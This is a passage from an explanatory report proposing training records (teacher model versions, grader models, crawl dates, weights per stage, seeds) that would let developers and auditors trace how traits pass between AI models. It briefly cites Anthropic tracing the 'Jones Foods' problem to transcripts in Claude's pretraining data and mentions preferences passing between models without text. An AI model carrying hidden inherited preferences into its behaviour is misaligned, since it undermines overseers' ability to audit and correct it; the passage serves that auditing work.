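Developers could avoid much of this investigation by keeping better records when they train each model. Hong and colleagues propose recording the type and date of every dependency, the evidence for it and the reason for choosing that source. Developers would need to keep more records than these to trace individual traits.

| Record | What it would make possible |
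|---|---|
| The model version, date and instructions behind each generated answer | Identifying the teacher of any example |
| The versions of all models that graded, filtered or rewrote data | Tracing preferences that passed without text |
| Crawl dates and the pages that an AI-text filter removed | Investigating indirect inheritance |
| The weights before and after each training stage | Finding the stage at which a trait appeared |
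| Random seeds and the order of the examples | Testing whether another model came from the same run |
| A second model's answers to the same prompts | Repeating the training with a different teacher |

Anthropic could trace the "Jones Foods" problem because it found the transcripts in Claude's pretraining data. A developer worried about trade secrets could keep its training records private and let an auditor search them.

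The records should include the final data and code, since summaries often leave out important details. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that one of NVIDIA's published datasets for reinforcement learning contains placeholder rows, which a separate script has to fill with data from elsewhere. Someone who read only the dataset would not see all the examples the model trained on.
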